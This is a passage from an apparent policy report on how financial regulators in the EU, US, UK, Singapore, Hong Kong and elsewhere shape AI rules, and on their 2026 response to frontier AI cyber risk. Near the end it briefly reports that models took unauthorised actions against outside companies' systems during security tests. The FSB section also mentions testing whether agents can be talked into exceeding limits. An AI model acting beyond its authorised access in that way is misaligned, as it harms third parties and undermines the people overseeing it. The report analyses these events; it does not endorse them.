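**Company practice.** Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reported for Euronews on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. The Foundation found that 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act in their disclosures. Of the companies citing the Act, 47% had headquarters outside the EU, which amounts to only about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample.

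Communication and financial services together made up 29% of those non-EU companies, or about 28 firms, only some of them financial. A company can cite the Act without applying it worldwide. Many of these companies probably sell in the EU and have to follow the Act there, so Hajdari's description of them as having no legal obligation is too broad.

Evidence from financial firms suggests they centralise their AI controls but don't necessarily adopt the EU's. In its January 2026 response to MAS, ASIFMA, whose roughly 150 members include banks and asset managers, wrote that many parent companies develop AI tools and their governance centrally for use across countries, and that many keep a single global inventory. ASIFMA asked MAS to accept these arrangements and to let a regional officer outside Singapore take senior responsibility for AI risk.

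If these firms were exporting the AI Act, they would have an incentive to ask Singapore to adopt similar rules. ASIFMA, a trade association, asked for the OECD's definition of AI and for judgements of overall risk instead of "fixed categories", which are central to the EU's approach. It cited Hong Kong and other Asia-Pacific regulators as models. This is only moderate evidence that the firms are not exporting the Act, because a trade association will usually argue for flexibility whatever its members do in private. Asking banks which procedures they use for borrowers outside Europe, and why, would test this directly.

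### The case for waiting

Defenders of the theory can fairly object that banks have had no reason to export duties that don't yet apply. Crum also thought in 2025 that it was too early to measure the Act's influence. A bank that has paid to build an EU-compliant process might well use it elsewhere. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that separate governance systems could be too complex, legally risky and inefficient for global companies.

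This objection is stronger for companies than for governments, because a legislature can copy a law as soon as the text is available. California passed a privacy law inspired by the GDPR in 2018, two years after the EU adopted the GDPR and within weeks of when it began to apply. The AI Act has been available in draft since 2021 and in final form since 2024, and financial regulators have published many AI texts in that time without adopting its distinctive features.

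Influence through vendors would be harder to see. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of organisations outside the EU with evidence from four African countries, treats a bank that uses a European AI vendor as a common scenario. A lender in Nairobi might, for example, buy a scoring tool from a company in Berlin. The vendor has to build in logs and a way for staff to override the score, and it would probably not remove them for one foreign customer. The lender would get some of the Act's protections without any Kenyan rule requiring them. The duties the Act places on lenders themselves, such as telling applicants about the system and assessing its effect on their rights, would not come with the software.

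Other vendors prohibit customers from using their models in lending. In 2022, OpenAI's guidelines already barred customers from using GPT-3 to help decide who is eligible for credit, as Siegmann and Anderljung noted. A global ban like this keeps a model out of lending but does not make any lending system safer.

Technical standards could have a wider effect. European standards bodies are writing detailed specifications for the Act, and a provider that follows the officially recognised ones is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. If international bodies adopted the same specifications, a bank in Singapore could end up using EU-designed tests that its regulator never mentioned. But European bodies can also adopt international standards, in which case international standards would shape EU practice. There is little to observe yet, since the missing standards were one reason for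 the postponement.

South Korea is the country most likely to have copied from the EU AI Act. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, four months after the EU's law entered into force. The Korean law lists sensitive uses, calls on companies to assess effects on basic rights, and sets extra duties for models above a computing threshold. No older financial rule or OECD text contains all three.

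Other similarities are weaker evidence of the AI Act's influence. Korea's definition of AI is close to the OECD's. Korea's two examples of decisions that affect people's rights, recruitment and loan screening, also appear together in an explanatory passage of the EU's 2016 GDPR, so they might still reflect EU influence, but from a different law. Korea's computing threshold, 10^26 operations, is ten times the EU's and matches the one in a 2023 American executive order.

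Korean legislators probably borrowed the EU's structure and vocabulary but rejected much of its strictness, including, as CEPA points out, its heavy checks before launch. That would be a partial de jure Brussels effect.

Even in Korea, the EU has not clearly influenced financial supervisors. Schwab and colleagues describe voluntary guidelines from 2026 under which financial companies should immediately report any AI incident that could become a systemic risk. Korea's AI Basic Act has no reporting channel for such incidents, so companies use the financial supervisors' existing one.

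## Are regulators competing to attract AI and finance?

Governments openly compete for AI and financial business, mostly with grants, computing power and publicity. There is much less evidence that financial regulators have weakened their AI rules to win that business. Singapore has promoted AI in finance while asking more of the firms that use it. The EU and the US federal government did loosen rules, but much of that had other causes.

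### Three versions of the theory

The best-known theory of regulatory competition is the "race to the bottom". Capital moves easily, so governments cut their requirements to attract it, or to spare their own firms a cost that foreign rivals don't bear. The political scientist Beth Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, notes that the phrase usually means standards fall below the best level, not that they all sink to the weakest rule. The theory is hard to test because nobody knows what the best level is. For example, a regulator that writes no AI rule may be yielding to competition, or may think its existing rules are enough.

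If there is a race to the bottom in AI rules, the pressure to loosen them should be strongest where business can easily move abroad, as in fund management, trading and advice to wealthy clients. It should be weakest in consumer credit, since households can't easily borrow from lenders in other countries.

The economist Lawrence White sets out two views on whether such competition is harmful. Supporters of common rules want a level playing field and fear the race to the bottom. Opponents think much national regulation stops markets from allocating money efficiently, so harmonising it would only make the inefficiency permanent.

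Strict rules can also attract business. A company from a country with weak investor protection may list its shares in New York because submitting to American law reassures investors. The legal scholar John Coffee argued in 2002 that such listings press foreign regulators to become stricter. *The New Markets for Securities Laws* cites Larry Ribstein's observation that this is a "limited" form of competition, since firms in Coffee's account opt only into stricter regimes.

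In a race to the top on AI, regulators would advertise demanding rules and firms would choose to work under them. That depends on customers or investors noticing which rules a firm follows. Investors can easily find out where a company has listed its shares, but few people choosing a bank know whether it keeps an inventory of its models.

In Simmons's account, the US dominated finance in the 1990s, and its market was so large that its regulators could adopt a rule for domestic reasons and keep it whatever others did. Smaller centres copied the rule or resisted it, depending on which was better for their firms. The US pushed them harder when their resistance did it more harm.

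| | Different rules abroad would harm the dominant centre | Different rules abroad would do it little harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller centres gain by copying** | Market pressure spreads the rule; an international body gives technical help | Market pressure spreads the rule; international bodies do little |
| **Smaller centres gain by resisting** | The dominant centre applies political pressure, often through an international body | Rules usually stay different |

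Bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, belongs in the top left. Banks lend heavily to one another, so a weak foreign bank could pass losses on to American ones. Foreign regulators also had reason to copy the rule, because banks with little capital looked like risky partners. After the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England agreed on a method, the central banks of the G-10, a group of rich countries, adopted guidelines based on it in December 1987. Many developing countries later adopted the 8% capital minimum without being obliged to. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) describes a similar motive in poorer countries, where large banks and regulators want a good reputation with foreign investors and supervisors.

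Money laundering belongs in the bottom left. A financial centre that doesn't check where money comes from attracts deposits that stricter centres refuse, so it has a reason to resist stricter rules. In 2000 the Financial Action Task Force, an international body, began publishing a list of countries that did not cooperate.

AI rules in finance mostly lack the conditions that made capital rules spread, which were a dominant standard to copy and harm that crosses borders. The US remains the largest financial market, but its bank regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance and the SEC has no AI rule. The EU has the most detailed rules but is less dominant in finance. Harm from AI also tends to stay local. For example, an unfair credit model in Singapore hurts borrowers there. By Simmons's reasoning, rules on lending and advice would therefore stay different unless firms found it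 profitable to follow another jurisdiction's rules. Trading is an exception, because systems that all sell at once could spread losses across borders within minutes.

### Europe's delay and America's withdrawals

The EU postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 partly for competitiveness, which fits a race to the bottom, but the technical standards that firms needed were also late. The European standards bodies had missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline. Without standards, a bank would have had to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means for a credit model, and its supervisor might have disagreed. The Commission's original proposal suggests that the missing standards were a real reason for the delay. It would have started the duties once the Commission had confirmed that standards and other support were available, with December 2027 as the latest date for credit and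 insurance. Legislators preferred a fixed date.

The details also fit badly with the idea that the EU was competing for financial business. Credit scoring and insurance pricing stayed on the high-risk list with the same maximum fines, and customers rarely shop abroad for these services. Banks did gain a lasting benefit, because the exemption for older systems now covers models launched during the 16-month delay. But every other kind of high-risk system on the same list, such as recruitment software, got the same delay. If the EU was competing for any businesses, they were probably technology companies.

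In the US, the SEC withdrew its predictive analytics proposal in June 2025, after a change of administration. It dropped 13 other proposals the same day, including ones on cybersecurity and funds' environmental claims, which suggests a general change of policy. Industry groups had objected mainly to the AI proposal's breadth and cost. International rivalry may also have made a new AI rule less welcome, because an executive order of January 2025 had made American dominance in AI a national goal. However, few retail investors could have moved their trading-app accounts abroad to avoid the rule.

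The US bank regulators' decision to exclude generative AI in April 2026 is a better test of whether regulators are competing. If smaller centres had to loosen their rules along with the US, some would have narrowed their own texts. Instead, Britain's PRA extended its model risk principles to stress-test models that same month, and Singapore included generative AI and agents in its Guidelines six months later. Neither has followed the US so far, though six months is a short time and regulators may yet do so.

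### Competitiveness as a legal duty

Some regulators have a statutory duty to consider competition with other financial centres. Since August 2023 the FCA and the PRA have had a "secondary objective" of supporting the international competitiveness of the British economy (particularly its financial sector) and its growth in the medium to long term. They must pursue it as far as reasonably possible while advancing their main objectives, such as protecting consumers, and while keeping to relevant international standards.

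This objective can't have created Britain's preference for applying existing rules to AI, because regulators were already asking how those rules applied in October 2022. It may help preserve that preference, because the FCA has to explain how any new rule it consults on, such as a special rule for chatbots, fits the objective. However, the FCA could also use the objective to justify a strict rule, by arguing that Britain's reputation for sound supervision attracts business, so the objective is little help in predicting what regulators will do.

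General financial reforms could affect AI more than any rules or guidance written specifically for it. In July 2025 the Treasury set out plans to halve the burden of the senior managers regime, which Britain relies on to hold someone responsible when an AI system fails. There is no sign in firms' evidence to the Mills Review that AI prompted these plans, since none of the firms argued for changing senior managers' accountability. But if the reforms weaken the regime, they will also weaken accountability for AI.

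The EU has been debating whether its securities authority, ESMA, needs a similar competitiveness mandate. Thiruchelvam (2026), in *Esma denies need for new competitiveness mandate*, reported in June that a member of the European Parliament wanted an explicit requirement, while an ESMA official thought the existing rulebook already covered it. ESMA's 2010 founding regulation mentions the EU's global competitiveness, but only in a recital, which imposes no duties. The regulation also tasks ESMA with preventing regulatory arbitrage, which in practice means stopping firms from shopping among the EU's national supervisors.

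The argument is about capital markets in general, but a mandate could still affect AI. ESMA interprets the MiFID II duties that apply to automated advice, and with a mandate it might have to consider what a strict reading would cost brokers in Paris compared with those in London. It is hard to say what a mandate would have changed so far, since ESMA's 2024 statement on AI, written without one, added no new duties.

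### Promotion in Hong Kong and Singapore

MAS has a more direct duty to promote its financial centre than any of these regulators. Its statute lists growing Singapore as "an internationally competitive financial centre" among its purposes, alongside supervising the firms there. In 2026 it launched the Future of Finance Institute to speed up the adoption of new financial technology, beginning with AI (MAS, *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance*, 2026). In November, MAS (2026) and the institute announced initiatives to support the government's AI missions for finance. MAS has still written the broadest AI guidelines of any financial regulator discussed here, although its duty to promote the industry makes it the one most likely to join a race to the bottom.

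Singapore is therefore the best candidate for a race to the top. Firms may well welcome knowing what their supervisor expects, but a lenient rule can provide that clarity as well as a strict one. Showing that the Guidelines attract business by signalling quality would require examples of firms that moved work to Singapore because of them, and the Guidelines don't apply until October 2027.

Hong Kong is harder to explain as a race to the bottom, because the SFC is strict about the kind of business that can leave. Many wealthy clients in Asia could keep their accounts in either Hong Kong or Singapore, but the SFC expects a person to check a language model's investment advice before the client sees it, which MAS doesn't ask for in every case.

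Hong Kong's government competes by other means, such as offering financial firms a local university's language model in October 2024. It had a practical reason to do so, because in July OpenAI had begun blocking access to its developer tools from places it did not serve, including Hong Kong. The block can't have been caused by the SFC's circular, which came out four months later.

Competition is one of four explanations for the spread of liberal policies in Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the subject. The others are coercion, learning and emulation. Learning fits Singapore at least as well as competition does. MAS turned the findings of its 2024 review of banks into guidelines for the whole sector, which a regulator with no rivals might also have done.

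### The Investment Company Institute's letter

Lobbying over the Singapore Guidelines gives a rare view of what firms ask for and what they get. The Investment Company Institute (ICI, 2026), which represents fund managers with $54.3 trillion under management, wrote to MAS on 30 January 2026, the day before the consultation closed. ICI praised MAS's work with the industry but objected to "detailed and relatively prescriptive" guidelines for AI. Fund managers already had to give investors accurate information and guard against cyberattacks, whatever technology they used, and ICI thought these duties could adapt to AI. It warned that rules aimed at AI could have a "chilling effect" on new products.

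ICI wanted MAS to concentrate on MindForge, MAS's joint project with the industry. It also asked MAS to review discussions at IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, which was then considering whether to do more on AI. If MAS still chose to issue guidelines, ICI wanted them to be proportionate and flexible, and to let global managers use their group's staff and policies.

ASIFMA (2026), the Asian securities industry's association, wrote on the same day and took a different position. It broadly supported the framework but objected to the parts that would cost its members most. It thought the scope was too broad, since a low-impact internal tool might need full governance, and it did not want MAS to treat complexity as a main driver of risk. It warned that requiring a full inventory entry for every use of AI could deter firms from adopting more. It also complained that the draft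 dwelt on risks and barely mentioned benefits, which might suggest that MAS discouraged AI.

| Request | From | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on existing rules instead of AI guidelines | ICI | MAS issued Guidelines for all institutions |
| Develop practical resources with the industry | ICI | The MindForge toolkit came out in March 2026, in addition to the Guidelines |
| Apply any guidelines in proportion to risk | Both | MAS did, as it had proposed |
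| Let firms use their group's AI framework | Both | The draft already allowed this if the framework met MAS's expectations |
| Leave out AI that suppliers use in delivering a service | ASIFMA | MAS kept firms accountable for AI that others provide as part of their services |

The fourth row is a smaller concession than it appears. Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, a law firm's summary of the consultation draft, shows that branches and subsidiaries of overseas groups could rely on group frameworks before either letter arrived. The toolkit wasn't a concession, because MAS had launched MindForge in mid-2023. ICI did not get its main request, and most of what it asked for as a fallback was already on offer.

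The clearest change after the consultation was that firms got a second year to put life cycle controls and staffing in place. This saves them money, and their complaints about workload may well have contributed to the change. Industry pressure in Singapore seems to have affected the timetable, but not the decision to have guidelines or their scope. However, one consultation can't establish a general rule, and firms may also have won smaller changes in the wording.

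The industry's divisions probably weakened ICI's case, since MAS could point to "strong support" for its approach from other respondents. Many of ASIFMA's members are large banks that already keep inventories and validate models, so the Guidelines would cost them relatively little, and they might benefit if smaller rivals had to catch up. American trade groups did better against the SEC's proposal, but they were asking a new administration to drop its predecessor's plan, whereas ICI was asking MAS to drop its own.

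### Products withheld or moved

Direct evidence of regulatory arbitrage over AI in finance is scarce. The public debate includes no well-documented case of a bank, insurer or broker moving an AI system to another country to escape a financial regulator's AI rules. ICI warned of a chilling effect but named no product that a fund manager had withheld. Such decisions would rarely be public, since a bank that leaves a feature out of its Hong Kong app has no reason to announce it.

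The better evidence concerns AI developers. The Centre for the Governance of AI found that developers delayed or blocked 11% of advanced releases in Europe, and linked this mainly to data protection law. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, denied companies based in the EU the right to use the models' image-reading abilities. A New York bank could use Llama 4 to build a tool that reads photographed payslips, but a Frankfurt bank could not. Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models. Meta had earlier blamed the unpredictability of European regulation for a similar decision, and financial supervisors had no part in either decision.

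Firms have limited freedom to choose their regulator even in share listings, where theories of regulatory arbitrage have been most popular. *The Political Economy of Global Stock Exchange Competition* (2025) argues that most firms cannot use arbitrage to obtain a high-profile foreign listing. AI rules matter much less to firms than a listing does. A bank deciding where to put a wealth management team will think first about clients, tax, staff and licences.

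The Hong Kong assistant in the earlier example needed about 13 full-time reviewers. If each costs HK$800,000 a year, the SFC's review requirement adds around HK$10 million to the bank's annual costs. Nobody would relocate a private bank to save that. But a bank with offices in Hong Kong and Singapore could offer the instant version to clients who keep their accounts in Singapore and the slower one in Hong Kong, as long as it didn't market the Singapore service to the Hong Kong public without a licence. If wealthy clients moved their accounts to get instant advice, the SFC would face real competitive pressure.

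A lender that moved abroad would still be subject to the EU's AI Act if its borrowers stayed in the EU. It could avoid the Act's duties more easily without moving, for example by splitting pricing from scoring or launching a model just before the deadline. Both are arbitrage in the broad sense. Supervisors could look for launches timed to beat the deadline by counting new credit-scoring systems in the autumn of 2027.

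## Do shared standards and older financial law explain the similarities?

A bank gets much the same advice about its models in Toronto, London and Singapore. Regulators wrote their AI texts from the same older documents, meet in the same international bodies, and supervise the same large banks, which buy from the same software companies. These links explain the similarity better than the EU AI Act or competition for business does. They account for much of what regulators ask firms to do, but for little of how hard each regulator presses them to do it.

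### Model risk guidance since 2011

Definitions are the best evidence that the rules have a common origin. The Federal Reserve and the OCC's April 2011 guidance on model risk defined a model as a method that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories, techniques, and assumptions" to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". In 2023, Britain's PRA repeated that list in *SS1/23* but replaced "quantitative estimates" with "output". Two regulators are very unlikely to choose the same list independently. The PRA also used "effective challenge", the American term for independent criticism of a model.

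Canada's OSFI issued the first version of its Guideline E-23 in 2017. Like the American agencies, it divided a model into parts that take in data, process them and present the results. It also limited the definition to quantitative estimates. Canada dropped that limit in its 2025 revision, as Britain had in 2023, while the American agencies kept it.

The link to Singapore is less direct. Most of the banks that MAS reviewed in 2024 had extended their existing model risk policies to cover AI, and MAS drew on the banks' practices for its Guidelines. The big international banks among them probably wrote those policies with the American guidance in mind, because their New York operations were subject to it. If so, the American guidance influenced Singapore's mainly through the banks' policies, which would explain why the two texts describe similar steps in different words.

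The Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that published draft AI practices in June 2026, defines model risk in its glossary as the potential for "adverse consequences" from decisions based on incorrect or misused models. This is almost the same as the definition in the 2011 American guidance, which is no longer in force. Two months before the FSB's draft, the American agencies narrowed their definition to adverse *financial* consequences. A credit model that turns away reliable borrowers without costing the bank anything poses model risk under the FSB's definition, but arguably not under the current American one.

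### Responsibility for systems that firms buy

Regulators agree most strongly on AI that a firm remains responsible for a system it bought, and this principle also has an older source. In February 2005, a joint group of banking, securities and insurance regulators published principles on outsourcing. They allowed a firm to hand work to a supplier as long as the arrangement did not weaken the firm's ability to meet its obligations to customers and regulators. That July, FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, told American brokers much the same.

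When regulators asked who is responsible for a language model that a broker rents from a technology company, they only had to apply the rule they already had for payroll processors and data centres.

### The OECD's definition of AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles in May 2019 that included a definition of an AI system. The US Congress put nearly the same definition into a statute the following year. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act instead listed techniques in an annex, including statistical methods, which might have classified many traditional credit scorecards as AI.

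The EU's legislators then moved towards the OECD's definition of AI. In November 2023, with the negotiations in Brussels nearly finished, the OECD revised that definition to cover systems that generate content and systems without explicitly stated objectives. The final Act follows the revised wording closely. The EU did not merely copy it, because the OECD made the revision partly with the EU's negotiations in mind, and most EU countries are OECD members.

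Financial bodies have since taken up the OECD's definition. The glossary of the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) defines AI as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. This is the OECD's text without its sentence on autonomy and adaptiveness. The shared wording still leaves unclear whether an old statistical scorecard counts as AI.

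Firms have their own reasons to want regulators to share a definition of AI. In January 2026 ASIFMA, the Asian securities industry's association, asked MAS to adopt the OECD's definition and to stop using "use case", "model" and "system" interchangeably. A group that keeps a single global AI inventory has more work when a tool counts as AI in London but not in Singapore, so a shared definition helps even if the duties attached to it differ.

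ASIFMA also wanted MAS to build on its older guidelines for technology risk and outsourcing instead of creating parallel processes. It asked for a longer or phased timetable, partly because firms had to align with several regulatory regimes at once. MAS phased in the final Guidelines but kept the earlier date for the inventory, one of the items for which ASIFMA had suggested more time.

The letter's 13 pages of requests show only two small signs of European influence. ASIFMA mentions the EU AI Act once, alongside Singapore's Veritas project, as an example of dividing responsibility between developers and users. It also suggests that a supplier might have to notify its customers when its AI threatens "the fundamental rights of natural persons", a phrase from EU law that sounds odd in a letter about Singapore. Some European vocabulary is evidently spreading through banks' compliance departments.

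### What the international bodies have issued

None of the four bodies that matter most here can make law. Their members are national authorities, which agree on standards and reports and then decide what to do with them at home.

| Body | Members | Main texts that bear on AI | What it recommends | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB | Financial authorities from 24 jurisdictions, international institutions and the other standard-setters | Reports of November 2024 and October 2025; sound practices, final version October 2026 | Authorities should monitor AI better; firms should choose from 12 practices | None; explicitly not a standard |
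| IOSCO | Securities regulators that oversee more than 95% of the world's markets | Guidance of 2021; consultation report of March 2025; supervisory toolkit of May 2026 | Responsible senior managers, testing, skilled staff, control of suppliers, disclosure and good data (2021) | Non-binding |
| IAIS | Insurance supervisors from more than 200 jurisdictions | Application paper of July 2025 | Supervisors should apply existing principles to AI in proportion to risk | No new requirements |
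| Basel Committee | 45 central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | Report on digitalisation, May 2024; principles on third-party risk, December 2025 | Banks should manage suppliers throughout the relationship | Principles that members are expected to follow; no AI standard |

IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, consulted on six measures for AI in June 2020, ten months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, and adopted them in September 2021. Three of the four core principles in the Hong Kong SFC's 2024 circular, on senior management, model testing and outside providers, closely match IOSCO's measures. The fourth covers data quality, which IOSCO's measures also cover. In March 2025 IOSCO published a survey of how firms used AI and the risks, including dependence on a few suppliers and staff who trust the output too much. The survey made no recommendations,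 but IOSCO followed it with a toolkit for supervisors in May 2026.

The IAIS, the insurance supervisors' association, published a paper on how its existing Insurance Core Principles apply to AI. It covers governance, robustness and security, transparency, and fairness, including ways for customers to seek redress. The paper is not binding, but the IMF and the World Bank use the principles behind it when they assess a country's insurance supervision. The Basel Committee has said the least about AI. Its 2024 report discusses AI as one technology among several, and its principles on third-party risk apply to AI developers just as they do to cloud companies.

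### Two years of work at the FSB

The FSB has done the most. In 2024 it warned that AI could make the financial system more fragile if firms depended on the same few suppliers, traded in similar ways, suffered more cyberattacks or used models they did not understand. It asked authorities to fill gaps in their data and check whether their rules were adequate. A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that, a year later, many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks.

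The 2026 practices are for firms. Four cover the whole organisation, including the board's role and clear responsibilities. Six concern individual uses of AI, from rating their materiality to testing and human oversight. The last two cover cyber risk and suppliers. The FSB calls the list a "menu" and tells smaller or simpler firms to adapt it, or use only the relevant parts.

The FSB is more specific about AI agents than most national regulators. Its draft raised the idea of adapting staff controls to treat agents "as synthetic employees", according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). One of its case studies describes a firm that bars an agent from all financial transactions until the firm has tested whether people can talk the agent into exceeding its limits. In the final version, published on 15 October, the FSB wanted firms to set risk-based triggers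 for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

The dates make it harder to argue that such bodies cause national rules to converge. MAS consulted on its Guidelines seven months before the FSB's draft and finished them eight days before the FSB's final version, and the SFC's circular is older still, so these texts can't have come from the FSB's practices. Influence ran the other way, since the lead of the FSB's AI workstream, Ho Hern Shin, is a deputy managing director of MAS, and the FSB cites MAS's 2024 paper and draft Guidelines, as well as MindForge's industry handbook. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes the practices as consolidating expectations that major regulators had already begun to form.

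The FSB's practices may have more effect on countries that have written nothing on AI yet. A small supervisor with two AI specialists will probably start from the FSB's list, and Skadden expects the practices to influence how supervisors work. If so, the similarities should increase over the next few years, and it will become harder to tell which country an idea came from.

According to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念* (2026), a Japanese news report, FSB members met in Basel on 16 and 17 November and made AI a priority for 2027, along with stablecoins, non-bank finance and cross-border payments. They discussed further work on AI-related fraud and on keeping systems running, partly because advanced models had raised the risks. They also discussed whether to update the FSB's earlier texts. The FSB will publish the work programme early in 2027.

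### Networks of regulators

Anne-Marie Slaughter described this kind of influence in *A New World Order* (2004). She argued that much of international government happens through networks of officials, such as bank supervisors and competition authorities, who deal with their foreign counterparts without going through diplomats or treaties. They exchange information, train one another and copy what seems to work.

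In a 1983 article, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field come to look alike: pressure from those with power over them, imitation under uncertainty, and the shared training of professionals. The last two fit AI in finance well. Few supervisors know how to test a language model, so borrowing from a text that a respected authority has already published is a safe choice. The people who draft these texts and those who respond to them often learned their trade as model validators or bank risk managers.

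Industry groups are also connected across borders. ASIFMA belongs to the Global Financial Markets Association, along with the main American and European securities associations, and the global body sent the FSB its own letter in July (GFMA, 2026). Banking associations from the United States, Germany and Spain also responded (FSB, 2026). A regulator consulting in Singapore and a committee consulting in Basel will therefore hear similar arguments from related organisations, which is another reason for their texts to end up alike.

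The theory's weakness is that it can explain almost any similarity after the fact, because officials meet so often that there is always a meeting to credit. It is useful only if it predicts something that the theory of EU influence does not.

### Separating common ancestry from EU influence

Dates and distinctive features help most in tracing where an idea came from. If financial regulators took an idea from older financial texts, it should appear in those texts before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the regulators' version should match those texts where they differ from the Act.

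| Feature of recent financial texts | Older source | What the AI Act does | Likelier origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of all models or all AI | US guidance, 2011 | Public register of high-risk systems only | Model risk guidance |
| Checks by people independent of the developers | US guidance, 2011 | Provider assesses its own credit or insurance system | Model risk guidance |
| Stricter controls for systems the firm judges more material | US guidance, 2011 | Fixed list in the law | Model risk guidance |
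| Firm answers for systems it buys | Outsourcing principles, 2005 | Divides duties between provider and deployer | Outsourcing rules |
| Means to switch a system off at once | Rules on trading algorithms | "Stop" button or similar for high-risk systems | Probably trading rules |
| Telling customers that AI is in use | MAS principles, 2018; HKMA principles, 2019 | Similar duty for chatbots | Cannot tell for later texts |
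| Definition of AI by inference | OECD, 2019 and 2023 | Nearly the same words | OECD |

The first four rows are strong evidence that the financial texts share older sources, because on each point they differ from the AI Act and match the older documents. The evidence on the switch is less clear. MAS's draft mentioned "kill switches", a term traders use for a control that cancels all of an algorithm's orders, while the AI Act has a "stop" button. This wording suggests that the idea came from trading rules. Some of those rules are in the EU's MiFID II, so Europe may have influenced the draft through its older financial law. Disclosure to customers doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations, since by 2024 a regulator could have found the idea almost anywhere.

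The theory of networks also predicts that a financial regulator's text will resemble those of foreign financial regulators more than it resembles the general AI laws around it. This mostly holds. The OCC and MAS both ask how much a firm relies on a system and what happens if it fails, whereas the legislators who came closest to the EU's approach, in South Korea and Colorado, were writing for the whole economy and had no model risk tradition to draw on. Even inside the EU, Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, used the EU's digital resilience rules for finance as the basis for its guidance on the IT risks of AI. EIOPA's opinion for insurers is a partial exception, because its topics overlap heavily with those of the AI Act.

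The FSB's reference list includes documents from the ECB, BaFin and the French cybersecurity agency, as well as from American, British, Canadian, Japanese, Swiss and Singaporean authorities, but not the AI Act. The omission is some evidence that the Act did not influence the FSB's practices, because the European Commission and the ECB are FSB members and could have pressed for its inclusion. But the FSB prepared the practices at the request of the American presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, and citing a European statute may have seemed tactless. Officials could also have drawn on the Act without citing it.

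### Common words and uneven force

Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a legal scholar, argued in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) that networks of national regulators struggle when countries' interests conflict or when their agreements need enforcing. Regulators answer to their own governments, legislatures and courts. They can borrow a definition without political consequences at home, but may face serious ones if they penalise a domestic bank.

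Britain and the US treat "effective challenge" differently. The PRA expects a named senior manager to be accountable for the framework that includes it, while a US bank faces no criticism solely for ignoring the current guidance. A validator could do the same job from much the same manual in New York and London, but the consequences would be very different if the bank overruled her.

Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve chairs the FSB committee that oversees the AI workstream. The Fed excluded generative AI and agents from its own guidance in April, and in June the FSB published practices that cover both. The two texts don't contradict each other, since neither is binding, but they suggest that agreeing on a list in Basel commits a regulator to little in Washington. Politics can affect even the terms regulators use. In a note to its November statement, the FSB explained that jurisdictions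 use different terms for AI, including the American "super intelligence".

Firms also have an interest in common wording without common enforcement, because shared terms reduce their paperwork and less binding expectations reduce their risk. ASIFMA, for example, asked MAS to make some of its expectations for firms that use little AI "illustrative rather than prescriptive".

Regulators that agree on a text may still implement it unevenly, as happened with crypto-assets. The FSB issued recommendations in 2023 and reviewed members' implementation in October 2025. Many had made progress, but the FSB found serious gaps and inconsistencies in the rules for global stablecoins, crypto-assets designed to hold a steady value, and warned that firms could exploit these by choosing lenient jurisdictions. Members had undertaken to implement those recommendations. The AI practices are less demanding, and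 because the FSB says they are not a standard, a similar review would have no agreed benchmark for judging a regulator that did nothing.

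## How did financial regulators respond to frontier AI models in 2026?

Financial regulators took years to arrive at similar advice on ordinary uses of AI, but in 2026 many of them faced the same new risk at once. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company did not release it to the public. Within four months, authorities in Britain, Hong Kong, Singapore and the EU had told banks to prepare for attacks that use such models. They asked for much the same precautions and relied almost entirely on existing cybersecurity rules.

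### Why supervisors were alarmed

Frontier models can find flaws in software that its makers don't know about, and write code that exploits them. This used to take human experts days or weeks and now takes minutes or hours, according to *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026). The board is the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole.

Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reported that over the summer models had taken unauthorised actions against outside companies' systems during security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute. Although these were tests that went wrong rather than criminal attacks, they showed that the models were capable of such attacks.

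A bank's main problem is having too little time to fix software flaws. Researchers who find a flaw usually give the software's maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. The bank then tests the fix, called a patch, because a faulty one can stop payments. Suppose a bank can test 50 urgent patches a week and its suppliers release 200 at once. Testing them all will take four weeks, while an attacker with a frontier model may need only hours to exploit a flaw.

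The Hong Kong SFC warned in a circular, summarised by the law firm Davis Polk, that models can also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Banks normally rank flaws by severity and fix the worst first, but that ranking is less reliable when minor flaws can be combined.

### The response from April to October

American officials moved first. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chief executives to the Treasury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). They had a head start because Anthropic had already been discussing the model's cyber abilities with the government, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes. White House adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting on television (Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank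 CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026)).

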